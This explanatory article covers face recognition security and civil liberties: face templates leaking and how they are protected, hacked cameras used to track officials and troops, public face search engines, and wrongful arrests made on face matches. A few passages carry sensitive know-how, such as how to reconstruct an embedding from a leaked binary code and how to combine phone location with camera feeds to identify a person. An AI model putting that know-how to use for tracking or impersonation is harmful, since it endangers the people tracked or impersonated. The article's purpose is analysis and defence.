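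That rate describes pictures submitted as files. A thief using one against a bank or a door would still have to get past a liveness check or feed the picture into the software. The rate is also little evidence about other matchers, which researchers need to test separately. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) always tests a rebuilt face on a different network from the one under attack, but its threshold for ArcFace is a cosine similarity of only 0.105. ArcFace embeddings usually contain 512 numbers, and two random directions in 512 dimensions have a similarity above 0.105 about 0.9% of the time. A threshold of about 0.16 would be needed to keep such chance matches to one in 10,000, the limit NIST sets for logins. Real faces are not spread at random, so the exact values differ, but a rebuilt face that passes this test could still fail at a bank.

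### Leaks of biometric data

The largest biometric theft with an official count involved fingerprints rather than faces. In September 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, announced that intruders had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. Its first estimate was 1.1 million. The agency said criminals had few ways to misuse fingerprints at the time, but that this could change as technology improved.

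In 2024, a website claimed to hold more than a million records from Outabox, a company whose kiosks scanned visitors' faces at clubs in Australia. Police arrested a man in Sydney soon afterwards. That count does not show how many records contained usable face data. The site also claimed to have scans of driving licences. These may be more useful to a fraudster than face templates, because the Amsterdam bank fraud needed only a document and its photo.

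### Three ways to protect a template

A revocable transform changes the embedding before the system stores it, so that the operator can cancel a leaked version and issue another. The simplest kind multiplies every embedding by a secret rotation R. Rotating two vectors together does not change the angle between them:

cos(Rx, Ry) = cos(x, y)

Matching is therefore exactly as accurate as before. After a leak, the operator can choose a new rotation and convert all the stored templates without asking anyone to enrol again. But a thief who also steals R can undo the rotation with a single multiplication.

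A one-way transform discards information, so that stealing the key is not enough to recover the exact embedding. For example, the system could choose n random directions and store only one bit for each, which records whether the embedding points towards that direction or away from it. For two embeddings at an angle θ to each other,

probability that a given bit agrees = 1 − θ/π

Suppose Anna's new photo has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with her enrolled one, a stranger's has 0, and the threshold is 0.45. With the full embeddings, the system accepts Anna and rejects the stranger. The equivalent threshold for bits is 65% agreement. With 128 bits, chance variation would make the system reject Anna about 0.7% of the time and accept the stranger about once in 3,000 tries. With 512 bits, both errors almost disappear.

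The longer code is more accurate but, at least with this simple transform, it is also more useful to a thief who has the random directions. The thief can estimate the original embedding by adding up the directions, each with the sign given by its bit. For an embedding of 512 numbers, the estimate has a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.37 with a 128-bit code and about 0.62 with a 512-bit code. Only the estimate from the 512-bit code would clear the threshold of 0.45 in another system that used the same network.

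Encrypted matching, the second approach, keeps the whole embedding. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute a similarity score by multiplying and adding encrypted numbers, while someone else holds the key that decrypts the result. Anyone who copies the server's database gets nothing readable. Accuracy hardly changes, but each comparison takes far more computation. If one comparison took a hundredth of a second, a user logging in would not notice the delay, but comparing a face with a million templates one after another would take nearly three hours.

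Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from changing who a template belongs to. In the Windows attack, the researchers swapped the account identifiers without decrypting the templates. A system also needs a signature that binds each template to its owner, made with a key the attacker cannot use.

The third approach is to store each template only on the user's own device, such as a phone or an employee's access card. An intruder who breaks into the company's server then finds no templates, and stealing a million of them would require attacking a million devices. Storing templates in the door terminal lacks this advantage, since one terminal may hold those of the entire workforce. Accuracy and speed are unaffected, but users have to carry the device and enrol again if they lose it, and the company cannot search for an unknown face among all its users. The device must also protect the template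 from the device's administrator, which ordinary Windows Hello does not do.

### Whether a leaked template is lost for good

An operator can stop stolen face templates from matching anything in the system by replacing the face recognition network and enrolling everyone again. With a revocable transform, the operator can do the same without replacing the network, provided the key did not leak too. *DiffMI* (2025), another study of rebuilding faces, calls embeddings "irreversible once leaked" because they encode traits that a person can't change, but this is too strong as a statement about the template.

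The claim is much closer to the truth for the face itself. Once a thief has rebuilt a convincing picture of it, the picture can remain useful after the template is cancelled, and may work against systems the victim joins years later. Protection then has to come from something else, such as a liveness check, a trusted camera or a second factor like a PIN.

The harm from a leaked face template also depends on how many photos of the victim are already public. If someone has hundreds of photos online, impersonators already have better material than any image they could reconstruct from the template, so the leak adds little to the risk of impersonation. The leak matters more for someone who has kept their face off the internet, especially if the record includes their name and employer.

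## Hijacked cameras and face search used to track people

An intruder with access to a city's cameras can find out where people go and whom they meet. In 2018, a person connected to a Mexican drug cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker, and that the hacker had identified an FBI official at the US embassy in Mexico City. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) made the case public, describing it in two short passages.

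### The FBI official in Mexico City

According to the cartel contact, the hacker watched people going in and out of the embassy and identified several "people of interest", including the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker then used the official's mobile number to obtain the phone's location and call records. The FBI told the auditors that the hacker also used Mexico City's camera system to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The FBI agent on the case said the cartel used this information to intimidate, and sometimes kill, potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

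The public version is redacted and doesn't give the number of victims. One passage uses the weaker wording "intimidate and/or kill", which leaves open whether anyone died. Neither passage explains how the hacker reached the cameras, so the method could have been a technical break-in, a stolen password or a bribed operator. The contact came forward in 2018, so Lyngaas dates the tracking to "2018 or earlier" in *Mexican drug cartel used hacker to track FBI official*.

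Neither passage mentions face recognition. A 2022 memo attached to the audit lists it among general threats to FBI staff, but the published account does not say that software recognised the official's face. Manual tracking is plausible. The city had 21,000 cameras in 2018, and dispatchers watched the feeds, according to Sapiens' *Inside Mexico City's Surveillance State*. Even in 2023, the cameras could not capture faces precisely, according to Biometric Update's *Flawed investigations, camera limitations plague Mexico City's surveillance system*.

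The phone's location would have made the search manageable. The city's 21,000 cameras produce 504,000 hours of video a day, which is too much to watch. But the city covers about 1,485 square kilometres, so there are on average about 14 cameras per square kilometre, and a phone location accurate to within 500 metres would leave only about 11 to check.

A hacker can also use a phone's location data to pick out its owner on camera without knowing what the owner looks like. Suppose 500 people pass a camera while the phone is nearby, and 1% of them would also pass a second camera by chance when the phone is there. That leaves about five candidates besides the phone's owner, and a third location would probably eliminate them all. The inspector general cites a similar result by MIT researchers, who could identify a cardholder 90% of the time from four card transactions.

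### Hacked cameras in war and crime

On 28 February 2026, an airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two anonymous sources told the Associated Press that hacked street cameras had helped Israel plan the strike (Kang and Mednick, 2026, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*). One said that almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras had been compromised for years and their data sent to servers in Israel. A particularly useful camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026), Israeli intelligence used such footage to compile the bodyguards' addresses, work schedules and assignments.

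The cameras were one of several sources, which also included a CIA informant. The claim about "almost all" cameras comes from one unnamed person, but two other statements make it credible that the network was badly compromised. Another group claimed in 2022 to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran, and an Iranian member of parliament warned publicly in September 2025 that Israel controlled the cameras at the city's intersections.

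Russia has used cameras to track aid to Ukraine. *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (NSA, FBI and partner agencies, 2025) describes a sample of more than 10,000 cameras that Russian military intelligence targeted. Ukraine accounted for 81% of the attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and nearly all the rest were in Romania, Poland, Hungary and Slovakia. In July 2026, Dutch authorities revealed that Russian intelligence had used cameras in NATO countries to watch arms shipments, according to Enikos' *Ρωσία* (2026). Some were household doorbell cameras, according to Crucitti's *Spionage-Angriff in NATO-Staaten* (2026).

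Iran has done the same in Israel. The head of Israel's cyber directorate said that Iranian forces took over a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute just before a missile hit the building in June 2025, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. In 2026, hackers linked to Iran got into about 250 important cameras, Israeli officials told The Wall Street Journal. *軍 헬기 위치까지 추적"⋯전쟁 정보망 된 민간 CCTV* (정, 2026) summarises the newspaper's investigation. A camera on a poultry farm gave hackers a view of Israeli forces near the Lebanese border. The farmer found that the camera's language setting had changed to Arabic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*.

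Hacked cameras can expose police too. On 23 November 2026, a hacker published footage from at least five patrol cars in the Mexican city of Querétaro, along with the cars' routes, speeds and coordinates and some officers' faces, according to Cinco Radio's *Hackean cámaras y GPS de patrullas en Querétaro* (2026). Some criminals install their own cameras. Vanguardia's *Decomisa Policía de Tamaulipas 293 narcocámaras en cinco meses* (2026) reported that police in the Mexican state of Tamaulipas seized 293 illegally installed cameras in the first five months of 2026, most of them belonging to organised crime in Reynosa.

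### From hours of video to one person's movements

Until recently, an intruder with thousands of feeds needed a team of analysts to watch them. Software can now do most of that work. A tracker joins one camera's detections of each person or vehicle into short paths. A neural network computes an embedding for each path from the person's face, clothing and build, or the software reads a vehicle's number plate. It then decides which sightings belong together. A simple rule joins sightings i and j if

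cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) ≥ τ and tⱼ − tᵢ ≥ d / v

where e is the embedding, τ the match threshold, t the time of each sighting, d the distance between the cameras and v the fastest plausible speed. If two cameras are 2 kilometres apart and the sightings five minutes apart, the person must have travelled at 24 km/h. The rule would reject the match for someone walking but allow it for a car. Sorting the joined sightings by time produces a record of one person's movements.

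Such a record of a single journey is unreliable. If each join is correct 95% of the time, all 20 joins in a chain will be correct only about 36% of the time. Routines are much easier to establish, because random errors rarely repeat. A car that parks beside the same compound on 20 mornings probably belongs to someone who works there, even if the software loses it on several journeys home.

Some cameras do part of the analysis themselves. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* explains that certain models send digital representations of faces (embeddings) along with the video, so that a computer can identify people even in a grainy picture. An intruder who accesses that stream gets the embeddings without having to run a face recognition model on the video. The security researcher Matt Brown found more than 150 number plate readers openly streaming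 each passing vehicle's plate, make and model to the internet.

### How a face search engine works

A camera record can show where somebody goes without revealing their name. A face search engine can often supply the name without a break-in because it uses photos that are already public. Its operator scrapes the web with a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves each photo with the address of its page. Another program crops every face and computes its embedding, and an index groups similar embeddings together. When a user uploads a photo, the engine computes the face's embedding and returns the stored faces with the most similar embeddings, along with links to their pages. The engine doesn't have to store names because a linked page, such as a staff directory or race result, often includes one.

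The index makes the search fast. Suppose it divides 10 billion faces into a million groups of about 10,000. The engine can compare the new face with the centre of each group and then with every face in the 20 nearest groups. That takes 1.2 million comparisons, over 8,000 times fewer than checking every face, though the engine will miss any matching photo outside those 20 groups.

A search of 10 billion faces with a false match rate of one in a million would return about 10,000 photos of other people, so the operator needs a much stricter threshold. Some look-alikes will still match, and police searches have sometimes identified the wrong person.

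In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a program that looked up strangers filmed with Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses. The glasses streamed video to a computer, which picked out faces and submitted them to PimEyes, a public face search engine. A language model worked out each person's name from the pages PimEyes found, and the program looked up details such as home addresses on sites that compile public records. The results appeared on a phone. In their video about the project, the students greet strangers as if they had met before.

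The students did not release the code, and their video of selected encounters does not show how often the system failed. The project matters because its parts were ordinary: anyone could buy the glasses and pay for the searches. A phone held at chest height could have replaced the glasses, which mainly make the photography harder to notice.

### Clearview AI, PimEyes and camera glasses under the law

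Clearview AI, an American company, sells face search mainly to police and other government agencies and has claimed to have a collection of more than 50 billion images. A 2022 settlement of a lawsuit in Illinois bars it from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to that collection, but still allows it to sell to police in most of the country.

European regulators have gone further, at least formally. Those in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. The Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024, saying that the company did not seem to have changed its conduct after the earlier fines. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputes that European data protection law applies to it. A British tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine against the company in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the British regulator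 did have jurisdiction. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned using AI to build face recognition databases through untargeted scraping.

PimEyes is open to the public. It tells users to search only for their own faces, but it did not stop the students who built I-XRAY from searching for strangers. In 2023, the company said it had begun blocking searches for children's faces.

Meta's glasses had no built-in face recognition when the students used them. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that the company planned to add a feature, called "Name Tag" internally, that could identify people the wearer was connected to on Meta's services and possibly others with public accounts. The feature would search fewer people than a web-wide search, but it would still process bystanders' faces without their consent. Illinois law requires written consent before a company collects someone's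 face geometry, and EU law gives special protection to biometric data used for identification.

### Who benefits and who is exposed

Supporters of face search point to crimes that investigators might not otherwise have solved. In a widely cited case, US Homeland Security investigators had pictures of a man abusing a child but did not know who he was. Clearview found him in the background of someone else's photo, which investigators used to trace him. Ukrainian officials have also used Clearview to look for children taken to Russia. In Mexico, officials say face recognition on surveillance drones identified a young man who had thrown Molotov cocktails in a cinema, according to Type Investigations' *A Mexican Surveillance Giant You've Never Heard Of* (2026).

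These benefits are real, but lists of successes omit the number of searches, the false leads and the cases that ordinary detective work would have solved anyway. The successes also come from investigators who can record a case number and answer to a court, so they support supervised police access much more strongly than they support a service that lets anyone photograph a stranger and learn where they live.

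A public face search engine can also help people find pictures of themselves that others posted without permission. The operator could allow this and block most stalking by requiring a live selfie that matches the uploaded photo. A determined stalker might defeat the check with a deepfake, as bank fraudsters have done, but the check would stop casual searches for other people.

Informants and undercover officers face the greatest risk, because a single correct face match may be fatal. An old photo on a relative's page, which they may not know exists, can link a false identity to a real name. Cameras installed to catch criminals can also expose informants and officers, as the FBI's account of Mexico City shows.

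### Securing the cameras

Many security cameras are easy to access. A 2026 scan by the security engineer Paul Marrapese found nearly three million unprotected feeds. This is only about 0.3% of the world's estimated one billion security cameras, but the count excludes cameras with guessable passwords or outdated software. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) links Iran to hackers who were looking for five flaws in two brands of camera. The manufacturers had patched all five, one of which dated from 2017, so installing updates would have blocked these attacks.

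Patching protects less against an intelligence agency, which can buy the same camera model and search it for unknown flaws. It offers no protection when a city makes the feed public, as with the municipal traffic cameras that Russian intelligence watched.

Check Point advises owners to put cameras on a separate network that can't be reached directly from the internet. This stops mass scanning, but Brown notes that cameras on private networks often have no passwords, because their designers assume that no intruder will get in. Each camera therefore needs its own protection. Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026) reports that in September 2026 hackers removed a roadside camera made by the American company Flock and copied nearly everything stored on it. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* that, according to a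 former Secret Service cybercrime expert, the incident did not appear to have compromised Flock's wider cloud network.

Ukraine has reportedly secured or disconnected about 40,000 risky cameras since 2022. Russia still hacked cameras in Kyiv in 2024 and at border crossings in 2025. Nobody knows how many more cameras Russia would have hacked without Ukraine's effort, so these breaches don't prove that it failed.

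### Deleting footage and checking searches

Deleting footage sooner limits what an intruder can learn about the past. Mexico City planned to keep footage for 30 days instead of seven, according to Mexico News Daily's *More surveillance cameras among new security measures in Mexico City*. The city now has nearly 120,000 cameras, according to Mejía (2026) in *C5 CDMX multiplica 14 veces cámaras de vigilancia en 15 años*. If all of them kept 30 days of video, an intruder could find about 86 million hours, compared with 3.5 million hours from 21,000 cameras at seven days. The extra weeks help police when a victim reports a crime late. Deletion does not protect against an intruder who copies the feeds continuously, as Israel reportedly did in Tehran.

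Query logs, which record who searched, when and for what reason, have exposed questionable searches by people with valid logins. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 entries in which police gave loitering as the reason for pulling footage of people in cars and on foot. In 2024, an audit in Evansville, Indiana, found that a police officer had used Clearview for personal searches, and he resigned. He had disguised the searches by entering real case numbers, but he ran far too many for his workload.

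That case shows why auditors need to compare logged searches with the work they supposedly supported. If someone made 50 private searches, auditors who checked a random 5% of all searches would have a 92% chance of sampling at least one, but the chance would be only 5% if the person had made just one. Logs therefore deter repeated misuse better than they deter a single search, such as one for an ex-partner's new address. They also don't record an intruder who takes video directly from a camera, bypassing the search system.

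### Opting out and banning scraping

A person can ask the face search engine PimEyes to exclude their face from its results. To honour the request, the engine has to recognise them in every photo it holds, including old or badly lit ones. If someone has 20 photos online and the engine has an independent 5% chance of missing each, there is a 64% chance that at least one stays searchable. Opting out of one engine doesn't remove a person's face from the results of others, and people can't opt out of engines they don't know about. Photo filters also give incomplete protection, because they can't protect pictures that a company has already copied.

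Bans on scraping avoid this problem by putting the duty on the company. The Clearview fines suggest that such bans work poorly against a company with no staff or assets in the country. The Illinois settlement had more practical effect because Clearview is an American company that wants to keep selling to American police, and a court can hold it to its agreement. A European regulator could get similar leverage by penalising local customers or ordering payment companies within its reach to stop serving the face search engine. This would make the copied photos harder to search from Europe, though it would not erase them.

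## Arrests made on a facial recognition match

Facial recognition can expose an informant or lead a stalker to someone's home, and it can also put an innocent person in jail if police act on a wrong match without checking it. In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face search matched him to the man they wanted. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

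### What the judge in Kentucky decided

Osorio sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime.

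A warrant usually protects the officer who makes an arrest, because a judge has already reviewed the evidence. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. Meredith also refused, for now, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law.

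The ruling does not establish that Kilmer relied on the match alone, because at this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Osorio still has to prove them. Other federal judges may disagree with the ruling, since a trial court's decision does not bind them. The largest open question is what counts as corroboration, because an investigator can often add something to a match, such as a witness who picks the same person from a set of photos.

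That question matters in cases like Porcha Woodruff's. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for ten hours. The case against her relied on both face recognition and a witness. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, argued in a brief supporting her lawsuit that an identification based solely on a face search result is inherently suggestive. The judge called her arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her suit against the officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Meredith's rule would help someone in her position only if courts decide that such a witness adds little to the match.

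### Why a search can name a stranger

A police search compares one picture with every enrolled face. With 10 million faces and a false match rate of one in a million,

expected false candidates = 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

If the culprit is enrolled and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates. A search for someone who isn't enrolled still returns about ten people, all of them innocent, and the list looks much the same to the officer. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, so the same false match rate would produce 16 or 17 false candidates per search.

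The risk also builds up for each person in the database. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported that British police forces ran more than 250,000 searches of recorded images in 2024. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) gives a newer figure of 291,341. At one false match per million comparisons, 250,000 searches a year would wrongly return each enrolled person as a candidate about once every four years. An operator would discard most of these candidates, and the people concerned would never find out.

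Police can shorten the list by raising the threshold or looking only at the top candidate. The result then depends heavily on how often the culprit is in the database. The table assumes that the software puts an enrolled culprit first 90% of the time. It also assumes that a stranger comes first in all other searches, and that his score passes a strict threshold in 10% of those searches.

| Searches in which the culprit is enrolled | Correct names per 1,000 searches | Wrong names, strict threshold | Wrong names, no threshold |
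|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 55 | 550 |
| 20% | 180 | 82 | 820 |

With the strict threshold, 89% of the names are correct in the first row and 69% in the second. Without a threshold, 45% and 18% are correct. The software is equally accurate in both rows, so an officer can't judge from a vendor's test results how far to trust a particular name.

A poor image makes the software more likely to return a stranger instead of the culprit. Suppose a clear picture of the culprit would score 0.70 against his custody photo, while the most similar stranger scores 0.50. Blur might reduce the culprit's score to 0.40. It would also change which stranger is most similar, but among 10 million faces there may well be another who scores close to 0.50. At a threshold of 0.45, the software would discard the culprit and return the stranger.

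### When a witness confirms the wrong person

Police often test a match by showing the candidate's photo to a witness. But the software selected this person because he looks like the culprit, so if the match is wrong, the witness is likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, a positive identification raises the probability of guilt to

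0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%

But a lookalike chosen from 10 million faces might mislead the witness 60% of the time. The probability of guilt then rises only to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

The investigator sees an equally confident witness whether the match is right or wrong. A second officer who compares the two photos also has trouble telling which it is, although a trained officer may notice a scar or a difference in the ears. Evidence unrelated to appearance, such as a phone record, a bank card or a work rota, is much better.

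Police in Florida allegedly had evidence of this kind and left it out. They arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). His lawyers write in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that he had never been to the city.

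ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer seeking the warrant failed to mention that the picture used for the search was of low quality, that Dillon had distinctive features the suspect lacked, and that a number plate database indicated his vehicles were not in the county around the day of the incident. The court has yet to decide the case, but the plate search would have been a good test of the match because it doesn't depend on appearance.

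Dillon was not the only person in the area to be misidentified. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of a 38-year-old man, called Nick in the story, after an investigation by Jacksonville sheriff's officers. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes the Jacksonville arrests to police treating search candidates as probable cause, the grounds American officers need for an arrest.

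CBS News reported that face recognition had been linked to over a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026. The true number is probably higher, since a defendant who never learns about a face recognition search can't blame it for the arrest.

### What British inspectors found

In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects British police forces, reported on facial recognition searches of recorded images. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but checked too little. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they acted inappropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's account of the report.

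Officers had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. When a picture shows a crowd, even a correct match may be of a bystander whom an officer then mistakes for the suspect.

The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted. This is a privacy problem, and it also makes searches less accurate. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search will return, on average, one false match from every million photos kept unlawfully.

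A year earlier, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to close no investigation before running one. The two positions are compatible if officers check every match properly. But requiring a search in every unsolved case will mean more poor-quality images and more culprits who are not in the database, which moves police from the first row of the table above towards the second. If officers acted on a wrong name in one of every 1,000 searches, 250 people a year would be affected at the 2024 volume.

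### Whose faces produce the errors

The inspectors also reported that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, as the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the British search tool had already shown.

An overall error rate can hide this gap. Suppose police run 900 searches for white suspects and 100 for Black suspects, and none of the culprits is enrolled. At the laboratory's error rates of 0.04% and 5.5%, police should expect a wrong candidate in 0.36 of the searches for white suspects and 5.5 of the searches for Black suspects. The overall error rate is below 0.6%, but 94% of the expected errors come from the 10% of searches that are for Black suspects.

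The make-up of the database also affects who is falsely matched. Most false matches involve people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, so someone from a group that police have photographed more often has more potential lookalikes in the database. Better training data can reduce the algorithm's own bias, but it doesn't change who is in the database.

Police decisions about whom to search for add to the difference. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports that Detroit officers used the technology to identify 68 Black suspects and one white suspect. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone in the street and check the face at once. Bot Mutiny reports that 24% of the people selected for these checks in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of the population. They were therefore checked at about four times the rate of other people. Some of the gap may reflect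 where officers were working, but people who are checked more often also have more chances of being misidentified.

### Why live cameras have a different error rate

A live system compares passers-by with a watchlist, usually of a few thousand people. The expected number of errors is

false alerts = faces scanned × people on the watchlist × false match rate

Police in Western Australia say their five-month trial scanned 1,380,882 faces, led to 122 arrests and produced nine incorrect alerts, according to a Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny. That is one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces. If the watchlist held about 5,000 people, like the largest one at Holyhead, the system made one error in roughly 770 million comparisons. At that rate, searches of 10 million enrolled faces would return a false candidate only once in every 77.

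Police could set their search tools that strictly, but they would lose many genuine matches. A live camera can be placed where people walk towards it in good light, while a recorded image may come from a shop camera near the ceiling. British forces had already complained of losing leads when police chiefs raised the threshold for searches.

Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the trial's error rate, which depends heavily on the denominator. Nine errors among all the faces scanned is a rate of 0.0007%. If the only correct alerts were one for each arrest, nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or about 7%. The first figure is a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, while the second is the chance that an alert an officer receives is wrong. Any correct alerts that did not lead to an arrest would lower the second figure, and neither figure includes wanted people whom the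 cameras missed.

London's Metropolitan Police reported an even better result from fixed cameras in Croydon, with one false alert in almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released its full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the count. Results also vary between forces. Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

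The consequences of an error also differ. After a live alert, an officer can often clear up the mistake in minutes by checking the person's documents, though being stopped is still unpleasant. A search of recorded images can wrongly identify somebody hundreds of miles away, who first hears about it when police arrive with a warrant. But live cameras scan everyone who walks past, almost none of whom the police are looking for.

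### The police case for using it

The UK Home Office says in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that face recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Officers also use searches to identify missing people and the dead, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The 122 arrests in Western Australia amount to about one for every 11,300 faces scanned.

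These figures suggest the technology is of some use, but they don't show how many crimes it solved. An arrest may not lead to a conviction, and police might have found some of the same people anyway. If "thousands" meant 5,000 arrests a year, and all of them came from searches of recorded images, there would be one arrest for every 50 searches. Police could reasonably consider that worthwhile, because a search takes much less time than asking the public for information or watching hours of video.

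No one can judge whether the benefits of these searches justify the errors without knowing how many convictions began with a match that independent evidence then confirmed, and how many innocent people the police questioned or arrested in the process. Whatever those numbers are, the harm to someone like Osorio is avoidable, because checking whether he was at the bank would not have made the real fraudster any harder to find.

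### Rules that could prevent wrongful arrests

Requiring police to corroborate a match addresses this failure most directly, but a written rule is not enough. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy of treating a match only as a lead. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a match alone likewise does not establish probable cause. Meredith's ruling may give such policies more force, because an officer who ignores them could now have to defend a lawsuit.

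The rule also needs to define corroboration as evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance. Otherwise, a line-up built around a lookalike would satisfy it. Dillon's lawsuit proposes image quality reviews, supervisor approval, and rules for line-ups based on software matches, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*.

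Image quality limits are easy to enforce because software can reject a blurred picture before the search begins. They would have prevented some of the searches that the British inspectors criticised, but they don't prevent false matches when the picture is clear and the person isn't in the database.

Logs make errors easier to discover. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, says police are not logging their use of face recognition, so people could become suspects without knowing why. In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously ruled that prosecutors must disclose any use of the technology in a criminal case, according to EPIC (2026). The defence can then ask about the picture, the other candidates and the checks that followed. Disclosure comes too late to prevent an arrest, but it could shorten a wrongful prosecution. Officers who expect such questions may also check more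 carefully.

American states have tried several limits on facial recognition searches. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, discusses laws that require probable cause or allow searches only for serious crimes, and favours requiring a warrant for each search. A warrant requirement would stop an officer from looking up an ex-partner or a protester on a whim. It would help less against misidentification, because a picture of somebody committing fraud would justify a search, and the software may still return the wrong name.

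An arrest warrant application is a better point to catch the error, provided the judge hears about the match's weaknesses. In Cleveland, Ohio, a judge threw out evidence from a murder investigation because police had used a Clearview match to get a search warrant. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause on its own, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The comparison is sensible because police can follow up an anonymous tip but have to confirm it. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

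The inspectors noted that Britain still has no comprehensive law on police face recognition. The government had announced plans for new safeguards and an independent watchdog a week before their findings appeared. Until Parliament passes them, forces depend on general data protection law and their own policies. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the data protection regulator has pressed for better record keeping.

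A complete ban would prevent every wrongful arrest of this kind, but police would also lose every useful lead from face recognition. The EU's AI Act is narrower. Since February 2025, it has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it in advance.

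Under the Act, police can still search recorded images, the practice that led to the American arrests described here. They generally need approval within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect, but not when they first try to identify an unknown one from facts directly linked to the crime, as in Osorio's case. The Act forbids any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.
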